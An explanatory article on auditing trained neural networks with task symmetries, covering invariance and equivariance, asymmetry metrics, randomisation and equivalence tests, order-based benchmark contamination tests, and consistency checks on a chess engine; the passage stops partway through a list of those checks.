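# Using Task Symmetries to Audit Trained Neural Networks

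## Task symmetries and what it means for a trained model to break one

A task symmetry is a change to the input that, by the rules of the task, leaves the right answer the same or changes it in a known way. Swapping the two numbers in a sum is one example, and rotating a game board by a quarter turn is often another. Neural networks do not automatically respect the symmetries of the tasks they learn, so testers can give a model two inputs that should receive matching answers and look for a mismatch. Mismatches are fairly easy to find, but people disagree about what they mean, since a mismatch may show a fault in what the model learned or may be little more than noise.

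Noughts and crosses makes a convenient small case. The three-by-three board has eight symmetries: four rotations (counting the one that leaves the board where it is) and four reflections. Mathematicians call this set the dihedral group. *Symmetry Alone Is Not an Ansatz* (2026), a paper on quantum circuits that classify noughts-and-crosses boards, relies on the fact that a win for crosses, a win for noughts or a draw stays what it is under all eight. Here are two boards, with crosses to move in both:

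```
X O .        . . X
. . .        . . O
. . .        . . .
```

Crosses can force a win on the left-hand board. They take the centre, noughts have to block in the bottom-right corner, and crosses then take the bottom-left corner and threaten two lines at once. The right-hand board is the left-hand one turned a quarter-turn clockwise, so the same plan wins there if its moves are turned too. There are eight such boards, because the cross can be in any of four corners with the nought on either neighbouring edge. Together they form an orbit, the set of all versions of one input that a task symmetry makes interchangeable. Some orbits are smaller, since a lone cross in a corner has four versions and a lone cross in the centre has one. The game's 5,478 legal positions fall into 765 orbits.

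Suppose someone trains a value network, a neural network that estimates the result of a game from the board, on a scale from −1 (crosses lose) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (crosses win). The correct value for every board in the orbit is +1. If the network gives the left-hand board 0.8 and the right-hand board −0.3 (invented numbers), that difference is a symmetry violation. A tester can tell that at least one of the scores is wrong without knowing that crosses can force a win.

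In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses. AlphaZero is DeepMind's game-playing algorithm, which pairs a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The trained program played optimally, but when the researchers checked every legal position, many of the network's value estimates were far from the true values. In some winning positions, the network confidently predicted a loss. Its estimates also differed between positions that were rotations or reflections of each other. These errors didn't affect the results of games because the search looked far enough ahead to make up for them.

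### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an input, g for one of the changes in the symmetry, gx for the changed input and f for the model. The model is invariant if its output stays the same when another member of the orbit replaces the input:

f(gx) = f(x)

It is equivariant if its output changes in the way that corresponds to the change in the input:

f(gx) = g f(x)

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which g leaves the output unchanged. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson et al., 2022) illustrates both properties with images. A classifier that separates cats from dogs should give the same label to a photograph and its mirror image. A detector that draws boxes around objects should rotate the boxes when the image is rotated.

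In noughts and crosses, the value of a board should be invariant under rotation, while the recommended move should be equivariant, rotating with the board. The value is also equivariant under swapping all the noughts and crosses along with whose turn it is. This swap changes the sign of the correct value for crosses, so f(gx) = −f(x).

An audit checks whether the model's answers obey the symmetry equations that the right answers obey. If they don't, the model has broken a task symmetry. A model that obeys the equations can still give wrong answers. For example, a network that outputs 0 for every board is perfectly invariant under rotation, and Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random, untrained weights can be more invariant than trained ones.

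### Why training does not guarantee symmetry

Nothing in a standard network guarantees that either equation holds. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each input, so training adjusts the weights on the top-left and top-right squares independently. The nonlinear step that follows can also break the symmetry. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) shows this with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the vector (1, 1) by 180 degrees gives (−1, −1), which ReLU maps to (0, 0). Applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (−1, −1).

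Training would repair this if the data held every member of every orbit and the network fitted them all perfectly. Usually neither is the case. The loss, the number that training drives down, scores each prediction against its own label and has no term that compares two members of an orbit. The data also usually contain some members of an orbit more often than others, although the rule treats them alike. This is called data asymmetry. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, point out that photographs show baseballs in any orientation but mostly show coffee mugs with the handle at the side. To measure data asymmetry, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell original samples from randomly rotated ones, which no classifier could do better than chance if the data were perfectly even. They found that several standard collections of molecules and 3D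 shapes were highly uneven.

A network trained on examples of a symmetry in some classes does not necessarily extend it to the others. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this with handwritten digits. They rotated every digit to eight angles, withheld the upright pose of one digit, and trained three common architectures on everything else. The networks did about as well on ordinary test images as on the training images, but considerably worse on the withheld pose. Using smaller steps between the angles helped, but training for more than a thousand passes through the data did not. Their theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide, accounts for these results. It predicts that a network gets the missing pose right when the neighbouring poses are similar enough to cover the gap and the classes are far enough apart, with no help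 from the rotation symmetry itself.

The usual remedy is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the examples to the training data. It works well for some symmetries but less well for others. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, calculated how much of a model's error on unseen molecules came from imperfect rotational symmetry. The share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, though it did not always stay that low. In a model that generates protein backbones, it was about 6% for one stage of the generating process after a million steps. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer on clouds of points and found that it learned rotations, shifts and changes of scale from few augmented copies. It did worse with transformations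 that distort angles, such as shears, even when it had many copies. So a model that had to learn its symmetry will normally still violate it somewhat, by an amount that depends on the symmetry.

Developers can avoid all this by building the symmetry into the architecture, but they often choose not to. One reason is speed. Shen and colleagues report that networks with built-in 3D rotational symmetry, called equivariant networks, are in some cases 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, partly because they lack optimised code. In other tasks, building in the symmetry saves time. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) tied the network's weights together because training with eightfold augmentation would have taken almost a month. Equivariant networks can also need careful tuning. The developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, found that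 they could do without built-in rotational symmetry and omitted it "to simplify the machine learning architecture".

Designers may also leave out a symmetry to keep an algorithm general. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's earlier Go programs used the eight symmetries of the board in two ways. The programs trained on all eight versions of each position, and during search they randomly rotated or reflected the board before each evaluation to average out biases between orientations. The second method is a rough form of symmetrisation, which means averaging a model's outputs over an orbit. AlphaZero also had to play chess and shogi, whose rules lack these symmetries, so its designers dropped both methods. As a result, nothing in the standard AlphaZero algorithm forces its value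 network to respect the symmetry of noughts and crosses.

Whether builders are right to leave symmetry out is still an open question. *Zatom-1* (2026) reports that an equivariant version of its molecular model trained faster and scored higher than the ordinary one, and Lippmann and Hamprecht describe the evidence as conflicting. Many models in use have only a learned, approximate symmetry, and these are the models in which a symmetry test can find violations.

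### How well the symmetry itself is known

A violation counts against a model only if the task really has the symmetry, and testers can be much surer of this in some cases than in others.

The safest symmetries follow from the rules of the task. Addition does not depend on the order of its terms, so a model that adds well should do equally well on both orders. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) tested gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, on 64 kinds of two-number addition. Both the model's performance and the internal circuits it used differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second. Nothing in the rules of addition justifies this difference. Even rules need careful reading, however. A chess position and its left-right mirror image are equivalent only once neither player can castle any more, because castling differs between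 the king's side and the queen's side. Swapping the colours and flipping the board from top to bottom is safe, provided the side to move is swapped too.

Other symmetries come from the format. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, or rotating the axes a chemist uses to record the positions of atoms, changes the description but not the thing described. These symmetries are nearly as reliable as those that come from rules, but a tester has to look for exceptions. For example, a correct option that reads "both of the above" becomes wrong when it moves to the top of the list.

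The third source is a norm. Most people think an employer should judge a job application the same way whatever name is on it. This symmetry rests on a decision about what ought to count, not on a theorem or a rule of layout. People who agree on the principle may still disagree about how far it extends, for instance whether a school or a gap in employment should count if it hints at the same thing as the name. A model that breaks such a symmetry may predict past hiring decisions quite accurately, and the objection is then that it bases its decisions on something that ought not to count.

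### Three families of test

Equivariance testing comes from machine learning. The tester picks a set of transformations, applies them to many inputs, and uses one of several formulas to measure how far the outputs depart from f(gx) = g f(x). The method suits images, molecules and boards, where the transformations have an exact mathematical form.

Metamorphic testing was introduced in software engineering in 1998. It checks a program against metamorphic relations, which are rules linking the correct outputs for two or more related inputs. This helps when nobody knows the correct output for any single input. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same number for x and π − x. The relation need not be an equality. A hotel search with an added price limit should return a subset of the earlier results.

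Fairness-style testing uses the swap test, which changes one attribute that should not matter, such as a name, and compares the two outputs. This is the simplest of the three procedures. The hard part is choosing the attribute and making sure that nothing else relevant changes with it.

### What may lie behind a violation

Go back to the network that scored one board 0.8 and its quarter-turn −0.3. Several different histories could have produced those numbers.

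- A spurious feature, meaning a property that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Perhaps the training games with a cross in the top-left corner came mostly from matches against a weak opponent, so that a cross there went with winning.
- An encoding artifact, an effect of how the input is written and not of what it says. If the network receives the board as a row of nine characters, the cross and the nought are neighbours in the first string and three places apart in the second.
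- An unintended goal. A program that chooses moves might have acquired the aim of filling the left-hand column, because many of its rewarded wins ran down it. Its scores would then favour the first board, where a cross already stands in that column, over the second, where the column is empty.
- Limited capacity or search. The network may be too small to fit every position, or training may have visited one board often and the other hardly ever.
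- Random noise. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data would put its errors in other places. Language models that sample their words can give two different answers to one and the same input.
- A symmetry that does not really hold. The tester may have overlooked something like the castling rule, and then the model is right to treat the inputs differently.

The last of these can be hard to distinguish from data asymmetry. Lawrence and colleagues treat rotated handwritten digits as a case of data asymmetry, even though an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, which suggests that rotation isn't a symmetry of digits. They argue that the two digits merely look alike and that classifiers can still separate them with high accuracy.

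Causes can also combine, as when a small network relies on a spurious feature because it lacks the capacity for anything better. But they call for different responses. A spurious feature, an encoding artifact or an unintended goal can affect the model's behaviour on inputs the tester never tried, so an overseer would want to know about it. Noise and ordinary inaccuracy are often tolerable. Anyone who uses these tests therefore needs to know when a violation points to one of those three causes and when it comes from something else on the list. A violation that reflects no fault worth acting on is a false alarm, and a fault the symmetry test does not show is a miss.

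Grupen and colleagues plotted the size of each of AlphaZero's value errors at noughts and crosses against the number of times training had visited the position. The errors were largest for positions visited rarely or never. A version that began its training games from random positions, and so met all of them, made no large value errors. Both findings point to limited search as the cause. The scores alone could not have shown this, because an opponent that played badly in the top-left corner could have produced the same kind of mismatch.

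## How asymmetry is measured in a trained model

One mismatched pair of scores shows that a network has broken a symmetry. To measure how badly or how often it does so, a tester has to combine many comparisons into one number and then work out how large that number could get by chance. The choice of metric matters because two reasonable metrics can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Scores for an orbit

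Take the orbit of eight noughts-and-crosses boards again, and suppose the value network scores them 0.8, −0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 (invented numbers, like those in the other worked examples below). The simplest summary is the largest difference between any two scores:

largest difference = max |f(gx) − f(hx)|

Here g and h run over all eight changes, and the result is 0.9 − (−0.3) = 1.2. The mean difference instead averages |f(gx) − f(hx)| over all 28 pairs of boards, and is about 0.36.

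The largest difference is better for detecting a rare, severe fault, but it depends on only two of the eight boards. A network that scored four boards at 0.9 and four at −0.3 would also have a largest difference of 1.2, although its mean difference would be 0.69. The largest difference also grows with the size of the orbit. If the scores differed only by normally distributed random error, its expected value would be 1.1 standard deviations for an orbit of two and 2.8 for an orbit of eight. The mean difference does not grow with orbit size, but one extreme score among a thousand barely changes it. Neither measure can detect an error that the whole orbit shares, such as a score of −0.9 for all eight of these winning boards.

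Many models output probabilities and not a single score. The usual way to compare two sets of probabilities, p and q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose a network gives crosses a 90% chance of a win, 5% of a draw and 5% of a loss on one board, and 60%, 30% and 10% on the rotated board. The KL divergence is 0.24 from the first to the second and 0.36 from the second to the first, so a tester has to state the direction. KL divergence also doesn't show whether the model's top answer changed, which is a bigger problem for an audit. In this example, a win is the most likely result on both boards. A model that moves from 51% to 49% on one of two options has switched its answer, yet the divergence is below 0.001. If a model acts on its top answer, the share of orbits in which that answer changes may be more useful,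 though it counts narrow and drastic switches equally.

Kvinge and colleagues proposed a general measure called G-empirical equivariance deviation, or G-EED, where G is the group of changes that make up the symmetry:

G-EED = (1 / |D||G|) Σₓ Σ_g m( f(gx), g f̂(x) )

D is a sample of inputs, |D| and |G| are the numbers of inputs and changes, and m is any measure of distance between outputs. When the output should stay the same, f̂(x) is the average output over the orbit. When every change should alter the output, as a rotation alters a recommended move, f̂(x) is f(x). For the eight boards above, the average is 0.6, and the G-EED is 0.225 if m is the absolute difference. For a classifier, Kvinge and colleagues use the KL divergence of each output from the orbit's average as m.

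G-EED is a mean over inputs as well as over changes, so a few highly asymmetric orbits can have little effect on it. Averaging in 99 perfectly symmetric orbits would lower the figure from 0.225 to 0.002. G-EED also depends on m. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary image networks with networks that have eightfold rotational symmetry built in, using handwritten digits. The networks with built-in symmetry were more invariant when measured by the straight-line distance between their internal representations of an image, but less invariant when measured by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of vectors. The cosine result reversed when the researchers stopped dividing by the typical similarity between different images.

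The earlier finding that untrained networks can be more invariant than trained ones applies to their output probabilities, probably because an untrained network barely reacts to its input. The internal features of the same untrained networks were much less invariant than those of trained ones. A low asymmetry score therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much the output varies between different orbits.

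Some of the measured deviation can come from the test itself. Rotating an image by 45 degrees requires estimating new pixel values from old ones, and Kvinge and colleagues suspect that the small errors this introduces build up from layer to layer. G-EED also requires a known group of transformations, so it can't test changes such as replacing a photograph's background. For continuous symmetries, an alternative is the Lie derivative, which measures how fast the output changes as the transformation begins.

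### The noise floor

When a language model samples its words, the rate at which it gives different answers to the same prompt is the noise floor. A tester has to measure this rate with repeated identical queries and subtract it before attributing a difference to the symmetry transformation.

Suppose a model recommends an interview for a job applicant 80% of the time, and 70% of the time after a swap test changes the name. Two answers to the original application disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and two answers to the changed one disagree 42% of the time. One answer to each disagrees 38% of the time. A tester who treated that 38% as the effect of the name would greatly overstate it. Subtracting only the original's 32% floor leaves 6 points, while subtracting the 37% average of the two floors leaves 1 point, which is the square of the true shift, (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. Comparing single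 answers is therefore a poor way to detect such a shift. It is better to estimate the two recommendation rates separately and subtract one from the other, which takes roughly 300 answers to each version for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point shift at the usual 5% threshold.

Free text has no such rates to compare. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) instead draw several answers to an original prompt and several to a changed version, then convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compare how similar the original prompt's answers are to each other with how similar they are to the changed prompt's answers. To test whether the difference exceeds chance, they repeatedly reshuffle which answers belong to which prompt.

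In one experiment, GPT-4 was asked a healthcare question after instructions such as "Act as a doctor". The doctor instruction produced an effect of 0.22 on the experiment's scale, which was within the range expected by chance, while a comedian instruction produced an effect of 0.32, which was outside it. The 0.22 is therefore not evidence of a change, even though it is about two-thirds of 0.32.

The noughts-and-crosses network gives the same score every time, so its noise floor is zero apart from rounding. But its violations would differ if it were trained again, so a claim about a training method, rather than one network, needs several training runs. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten networks of each type for their comparison on digits.

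### The randomisation test

If a network has no noise, a single nonzero difference shows that it is not exactly invariant. It is harder to tell whether the differences have a pattern. Suppose a tester suspects that the network overvalues crosses in the left-hand column. The tester draws eight random positions with more crosses on the left than on the right, scores each position and its mirror image, and subtracts the mirror image's score from the original's. The differences are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3.

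If the network has no systematic preference for either side, each difference was as likely to come out with the opposite sign. Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, set out the general recipe, which goes like this here:

1. Choose a statistic in advance and compute it. Here it is the total of the differences, ignoring its sign, which is 2.4.
2. Apply a random symmetry to each observation. For each position, toss a coin and on heads exchange the board with its mirror image, which flips the sign of the difference.
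3. Recompute the statistic on the altered data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B times, and calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of rounds with a statistic at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + B)

Eight coins can fall in only 256 ways, so the tester can check them all. The total reaches 2.4 in four of them: the observed pattern, the pattern with every sign positive, and the reverse of each. The p-value is 4/256, or about 0.016. With 999 random rounds, the tester would expect about 16 to reach 2.4, which gives nearly the same p-value. At the 5% threshold, the tester would conclude that the network favours the left.

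The test limits false alarms because, if there is no preference, the observed data are one more random arrangement. Their statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. The 1 in the formula counts the observed arrangement and prevents a p-value of zero. The test doesn't require knowing how the network's scores are distributed. Chiu and colleagues prove that the guarantee also holds for continuous symmetries such as rotation by any angle.

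The guarantee requires independent observations. The test would count eight near-copies of one position as eight pieces of evidence, though they amount to something closer to one. The guarantee also covers only a single test. A tester who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

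The p-value also doesn't measure how large a violation is. If the differences had been four of +0.6 and four of −0.6, their total would be zero and the test would find nothing, although the network would be breaking the symmetry more badly than before. A tester who cares about violations in both directions needs a measure of size, such as the mean absolute difference, alongside the p-value.

### Testing the data and testing the model

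Researchers also use the same kind of test on data. *Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) presents tests of whether a sample comes from a distribution that the symmetry leaves unchanged. Like the classifier of Lawrence and colleagues, these tests look for asymmetry in the data. Even if a sample fails, the correct answers may still follow the symmetry perfectly.

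Christie and Aston (2022), in *Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance*, test whether a dataset's labels follow a symmetry before anyone trains a model. They take an example, apply the transformation, find the nearest real example in the dataset and compare the two labels. If the symmetry holds and labels do not change abruptly between similar inputs, the two labels should differ only by a limited amount plus noise. Using this method, they correctly found that mirror reflection is not a symmetry of handwritten digits, since a mirrored 3 is no longer a 3. The check is worth making because, as they also show, a model with a false symmetry built in keeps an error that no amount of data removes.

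A dataset usually contains only one member of each orbit, but an auditor of a trained model can generate the others and query the model on all of them without knowing any labels. However, the result describes only the model, not the task. A classifier that gives a 3 and its mirror image the same label will pass a reflection test, even though it should distinguish them.

### When a test finds nothing

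A large p-value can mean that there is no asymmetry or that the tester collected too little data to detect it. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) discusses this problem for comparisons of distributions. It also discusses the opposite problem, that a test with enough data will reject exact equality because exact equality hardly ever holds in practice. The same happens when testing networks with a learned symmetry, because they nearly always violate it slightly. It is more useful to test whether the asymmetry is smaller than some amount that matters.

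An equivalence test does this by reversing the starting assumption. The tester picks a margin θ and assumes that the asymmetry is at least that large until the data show otherwise. In the simplest version, the two one-sided tests procedure, the tester must reject both "the mean difference is θ or more" and "the mean difference is −θ or less". Suppose the margin is 0.05, and 400 mirrored pairs have a mean difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√400 = 0.01, so the mean lies four standard errors from the upper limit and six from the lower. Both distances exceed the 1.64 that a 5% threshold requires, so the tester can conclude that any average preference is smaller than 0.05. If eight pairs had given the same mean and standard deviation, the standard error would be 0.07. An ordinary test would find no asymmetry, but an equivalence test could not rule out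 one as large as 0.05.

The margin is a judgement about how much asymmetry is tolerable, and a tester who sets it after seeing the results can get almost any result they want. An equivalence test on the mean also misses differences that cancel out. Liu and Gandy's tests avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions, but their version based on a normal approximation can declare equivalence too often when the margin is small. A version based on resampling controls that error better but is less likely to declare equivalence when two distributions really are close.

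There is a simpler rule when each trial either passes or fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 swap tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure.

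The trials must be independent random draws from the inputs the claim is about. Handwritten prompts do not qualify, and a bound for one kind of input does not apply to another. Even a valid bound does not rule out rare faults. If a model fails on one input in a million, 300 random tests will almost certainly all pass. Noughts and crosses is small enough that a tester can avoid this problem by checking all 765 orbits.

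### A test for benchmark contamination

The clearest case of a symmetry test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate uses the order of examples in a dataset. Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions. If a benchmark was in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers, in which case its score overstates its ability. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, but *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) showed that they can sometimes detect this contamination from the probabilities the model assigns to text.

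Most benchmarks are collections of separate questions whose order carries no meaning. Statisticians call such a collection exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely. A model that was not trained on the benchmark file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, but a model that was trained on it may have memorised the order. The tester joins the questions into one text, records the probability the model assigns to it, and does the same for many shuffled versions. The p-value comes from the formula above, with shuffles as the random symmetries.

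This works even if the model itself is not symmetric. The model may well favour some orders, such as those that put similar questions side by side, but the false-alarm rate is still exact because the published order is just another random shuffle to a model that never saw the file.

The plain version is slow because small p-values require many shuffles. With 100 shuffles, the p-value can never fall below about 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version that splits the dataset into blocks of neighbouring questions, or shards. For each shard, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the mean difference across shards is above zero. This version can produce extremely small p-values, but its guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples and assumes that the questions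 are independent draws from one source.

To find out what the test could detect, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on Wikipedia text and planted ten test sets in the data. Most of these sets had about 1,000 questions, and together they made up about a thousandth of the text.

| Copies planted | Test sets | p-value, plain test | p-value, sharded test |
|---|---|---|---|
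| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less |
| 50 | 3 | 0.009 | numerically zero |
| 100 | 1 | 0.009 | numerically zero |

The test detected none of the sets that appeared once. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, the detection threshold was around four, though some sets were detected at two.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions, which they cautioned is borderline given the number of tests. They used BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, as a negative control. They excluded 14 of the 57 files in the MMLU benchmark because the test flagged models that could not have seen them, which suggests that the order of a published file is not always arbitrary.

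Later uses of the test also have this problem. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) applied it to seven newer models and seven benchmarks and flagged 45 of the 49 pairs as contaminated. Contamination may have become that common, but the paper describes no negative control and no check that the order of the questions was arbitrary. If a file groups its questions by topic, a model could assign a higher probability to the published order without having been trained on it.

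Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) used controls in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, and one of them exposed a probable false alarm. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the test flagged the model LLaVA-OneVision with a p-value of 0.002. It also flagged BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model with no documented training on medical questions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the published order, which groups questions by source slide, although a second general-purpose model showed no effect. Other hits survived the controls. On a public copy of the OmniMedVQA benchmark, the test flagged all five models under suspicion but not BLIP-2. The surviving hits are hard to interpret, however, because the paper describes scoring each answer separately, given its own image and question, and doesn't make clear how the order of the questions affects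 the total.

A tester can be sure that an order is arbitrary if someone shuffled it. Oren and colleagues urge benchmark creators to shuffle their benchmarks and to say that they did. Developers already shuffle training data, and Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used that shuffle to build a related test of whether one model derives from another. Language models remember later training examples somewhat better than earlier ones, so a derived model should give higher probabilities to text that came late in the original's training. An independent model's probabilities should not correlate with that training order, whatever the data contain. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, and in all but six cases the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower.

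The contamination test also often misses contamination. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports results for models deliberately contaminated with either original benchmarks or translations. The test detected the models trained on the original MathQA benchmark and one trained on a German version of MMLU, but none of the others. Oren and colleagues had warned that the test looks only for verbatim copies. It also depends on the questions staying in their original order, so it could find nothing if a developer shuffled individual questions into the training data.

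Other detectors do not depend on order, but they lack the guarantee that comes with it. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of these detectors on 25 models and found that they were right in 201 of 335 cases. One compares the suspect questions with a set that the model has certainly not seen, and it raised false alarms when the two sets differed in style or content. Oren and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it creates the comparison set by shuffling the suspect questions themselves.

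A negative result is stronger evidence against contamination when the test has more power, meaning a higher chance of detecting contamination that is present. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) calculate this power for detectors that score questions one by one. It depends on α × e × √m, where α is the share of questions the model has seen, m is the number of questions tested, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. An 80% chance of detection at the 5% threshold requires about (2.49 / αe)² questions. If the model has seen a tenth of the benchmark and e is 0.5, the test needs nearly 2,500 questions, more than many benchmarks contain.

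The formula was unreliable when it prescribed small samples, and it failed in all nine settings where Shihab and colleagues checked it directly. Simulating the planned test gave conservative sample sizes.

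## The view that a broken symmetry proves an error

On the strictest view, a symmetry violation is enough by itself to prove an error. If the rules of a task give two inputs the same right answer and a model answers them differently, the model is wrong about at least one of them. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, understand how the model works or be good at the task. A chess beginner can prove this way that a program far stronger than any human has misjudged a position. This makes the approach attractive for overseeing AI systems whose individual decisions people can't check.

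### Testing without an answer key

The usual way to test a program is to run it on an input and compare its output with the correct one. Software engineers call the source of the correct output a test oracle. It may be a table of known answers, an older program or a human expert. The test-oracle problem is that many programs have no oracle, often because people wrote them to find answers they couldn't get otherwise.

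*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way round this problem. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network, such as a road map. On a large map it is very hard to confirm that no other path is shorter. But if every road has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from c to a must equal the shortest distance from a to c. Chen and colleagues put a bug into a standard algorithm so that it overwrote a point's recorded distance even when the new route was longer. The program then gave 34 as the distance from c to a. They showed that running the journey backwards, and in two stages, would expose the bug without anyone knowing the true distance.

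They also argued that testers were wasting the tests their programs passed. In another example, a faulty search program looks up 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports that it is in sixth place. But whenever the program moves to the right half of the list, it wrongly skips the entry just after the midpoint. Looking up 18 and 40, the neighbours of 25, reveals the bug. The tester can use the correct answer to the first test to work out which tests to run next and what they should return.

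Metamorphic testing is now widespread. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) counts more than 5,450 entries on Google Scholar that mention it and reports uses at Meta, NASA and Google. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which Chen co-wrote, surveys 93 studies and defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the function the program is meant to compute. Any correct program must satisfy it, so a program that violates it has a fault. A task symmetry is a simple kind of metamorphic relation, and the same reasoning applies to a neural network.

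### How wrong the model must be

The argument also gives the size of the error. Let v be the true value that x and gx share, and let d be the difference between the model's two outputs. Then

d = |f(x) − f(gx)| ≤ |f(x) − v| + |f(gx) − v|

because going from one output to the other by way of v can't be shorter than going directly. The two terms on the right are the model's two errors. If they add up to d or more, they can't both be smaller than d/2. So at least one output is wrong by d/2 or more.

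The network scored one noughts-and-crosses board 0.8 and its quarter-turn −0.3. The scores differ by 1.1, so at least one is wrong by 0.55 or more. Crosses can in fact force a win, so v is 1 and the errors are 0.2 and 1.3. If crosses were losing, the errors would be 1.8 and 0.7, and the first score would be the worse one. A tester therefore can't tell from the comparison alone which of the two boards the network misjudged.

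Knowing which true values are possible can tighten the bound. Both errors are 0.55 only if v is 0.25, midway between the scores, but the value of a noughts-and-crosses position must be −1, 0 or 1. For these values, the larger error is 1.8, 0.8 or 1.3 respectively, so at least one score is wrong by 0.8 or more.

The derivation works for any v, so it doesn't matter if people disagree about what the true value is. One person may think a weather forecast should match an objective probability and another that it should match what happens, which is either 0 or 1. The bound holds on both readings. It also extends to other relations:

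- If the symmetry should reverse the sign of the output, the tester reverses one output first, and d becomes |f(x) + f(gx)|.
- If one true value must be at least as large as another, and the model's outputs are in the wrong order by d, at least one is wrong by d/2 or more.
- If the two true values may differ by up to e, at least one output is wrong by (d − e)/2 or more.

For a whole orbit there is an exact version. The average squared error splits into two parts:

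average squared error = variance of the outputs + (average output − v)²

The variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from their own mean. For the eight scores used earlier (0.8, −0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), the variance is 0.125 and the mean is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the true value of 1. The average squared error is 0.125 + 0.16 = 0.285, where 0.16 is the square of the 0.4 error that the whole orbit shares. A tester can calculate the 0.125 without knowing v.

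### Four checks on a superhuman chess program

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this reasoning to models that may be better at a task than anyone available to judge them. They wrote their rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Under each rule, if a relation P holds between inputs, the true answers must satisfy a relation Q. A person can verify P, so if P holds and the model's outputs break Q, at least one output is wrong. One counterexample is enough to prove an error, but proving that a model never breaks such a rule is usually too hard. The researchers mostly chose rules that hold without exception, and accepted that they would find fewer faults.

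Their main subject was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does. It rates a position from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (the player to move wins). Leela uses its estimate of the chance of winning to choose moves, as the researchers point out in a post about the work, *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, so a wrong estimate can cost it a game. They made four checks:

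- Board transformations. Without pawns, which move in only one direction, and without castling, all eight rotations and reflections of a chessboard are equivalent.
- Side-swapping, which the paper calls position mirroring. White gets Black's pieces and Black gets White's, with everything else adjusted to match.
- Forced moves. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value of the game.
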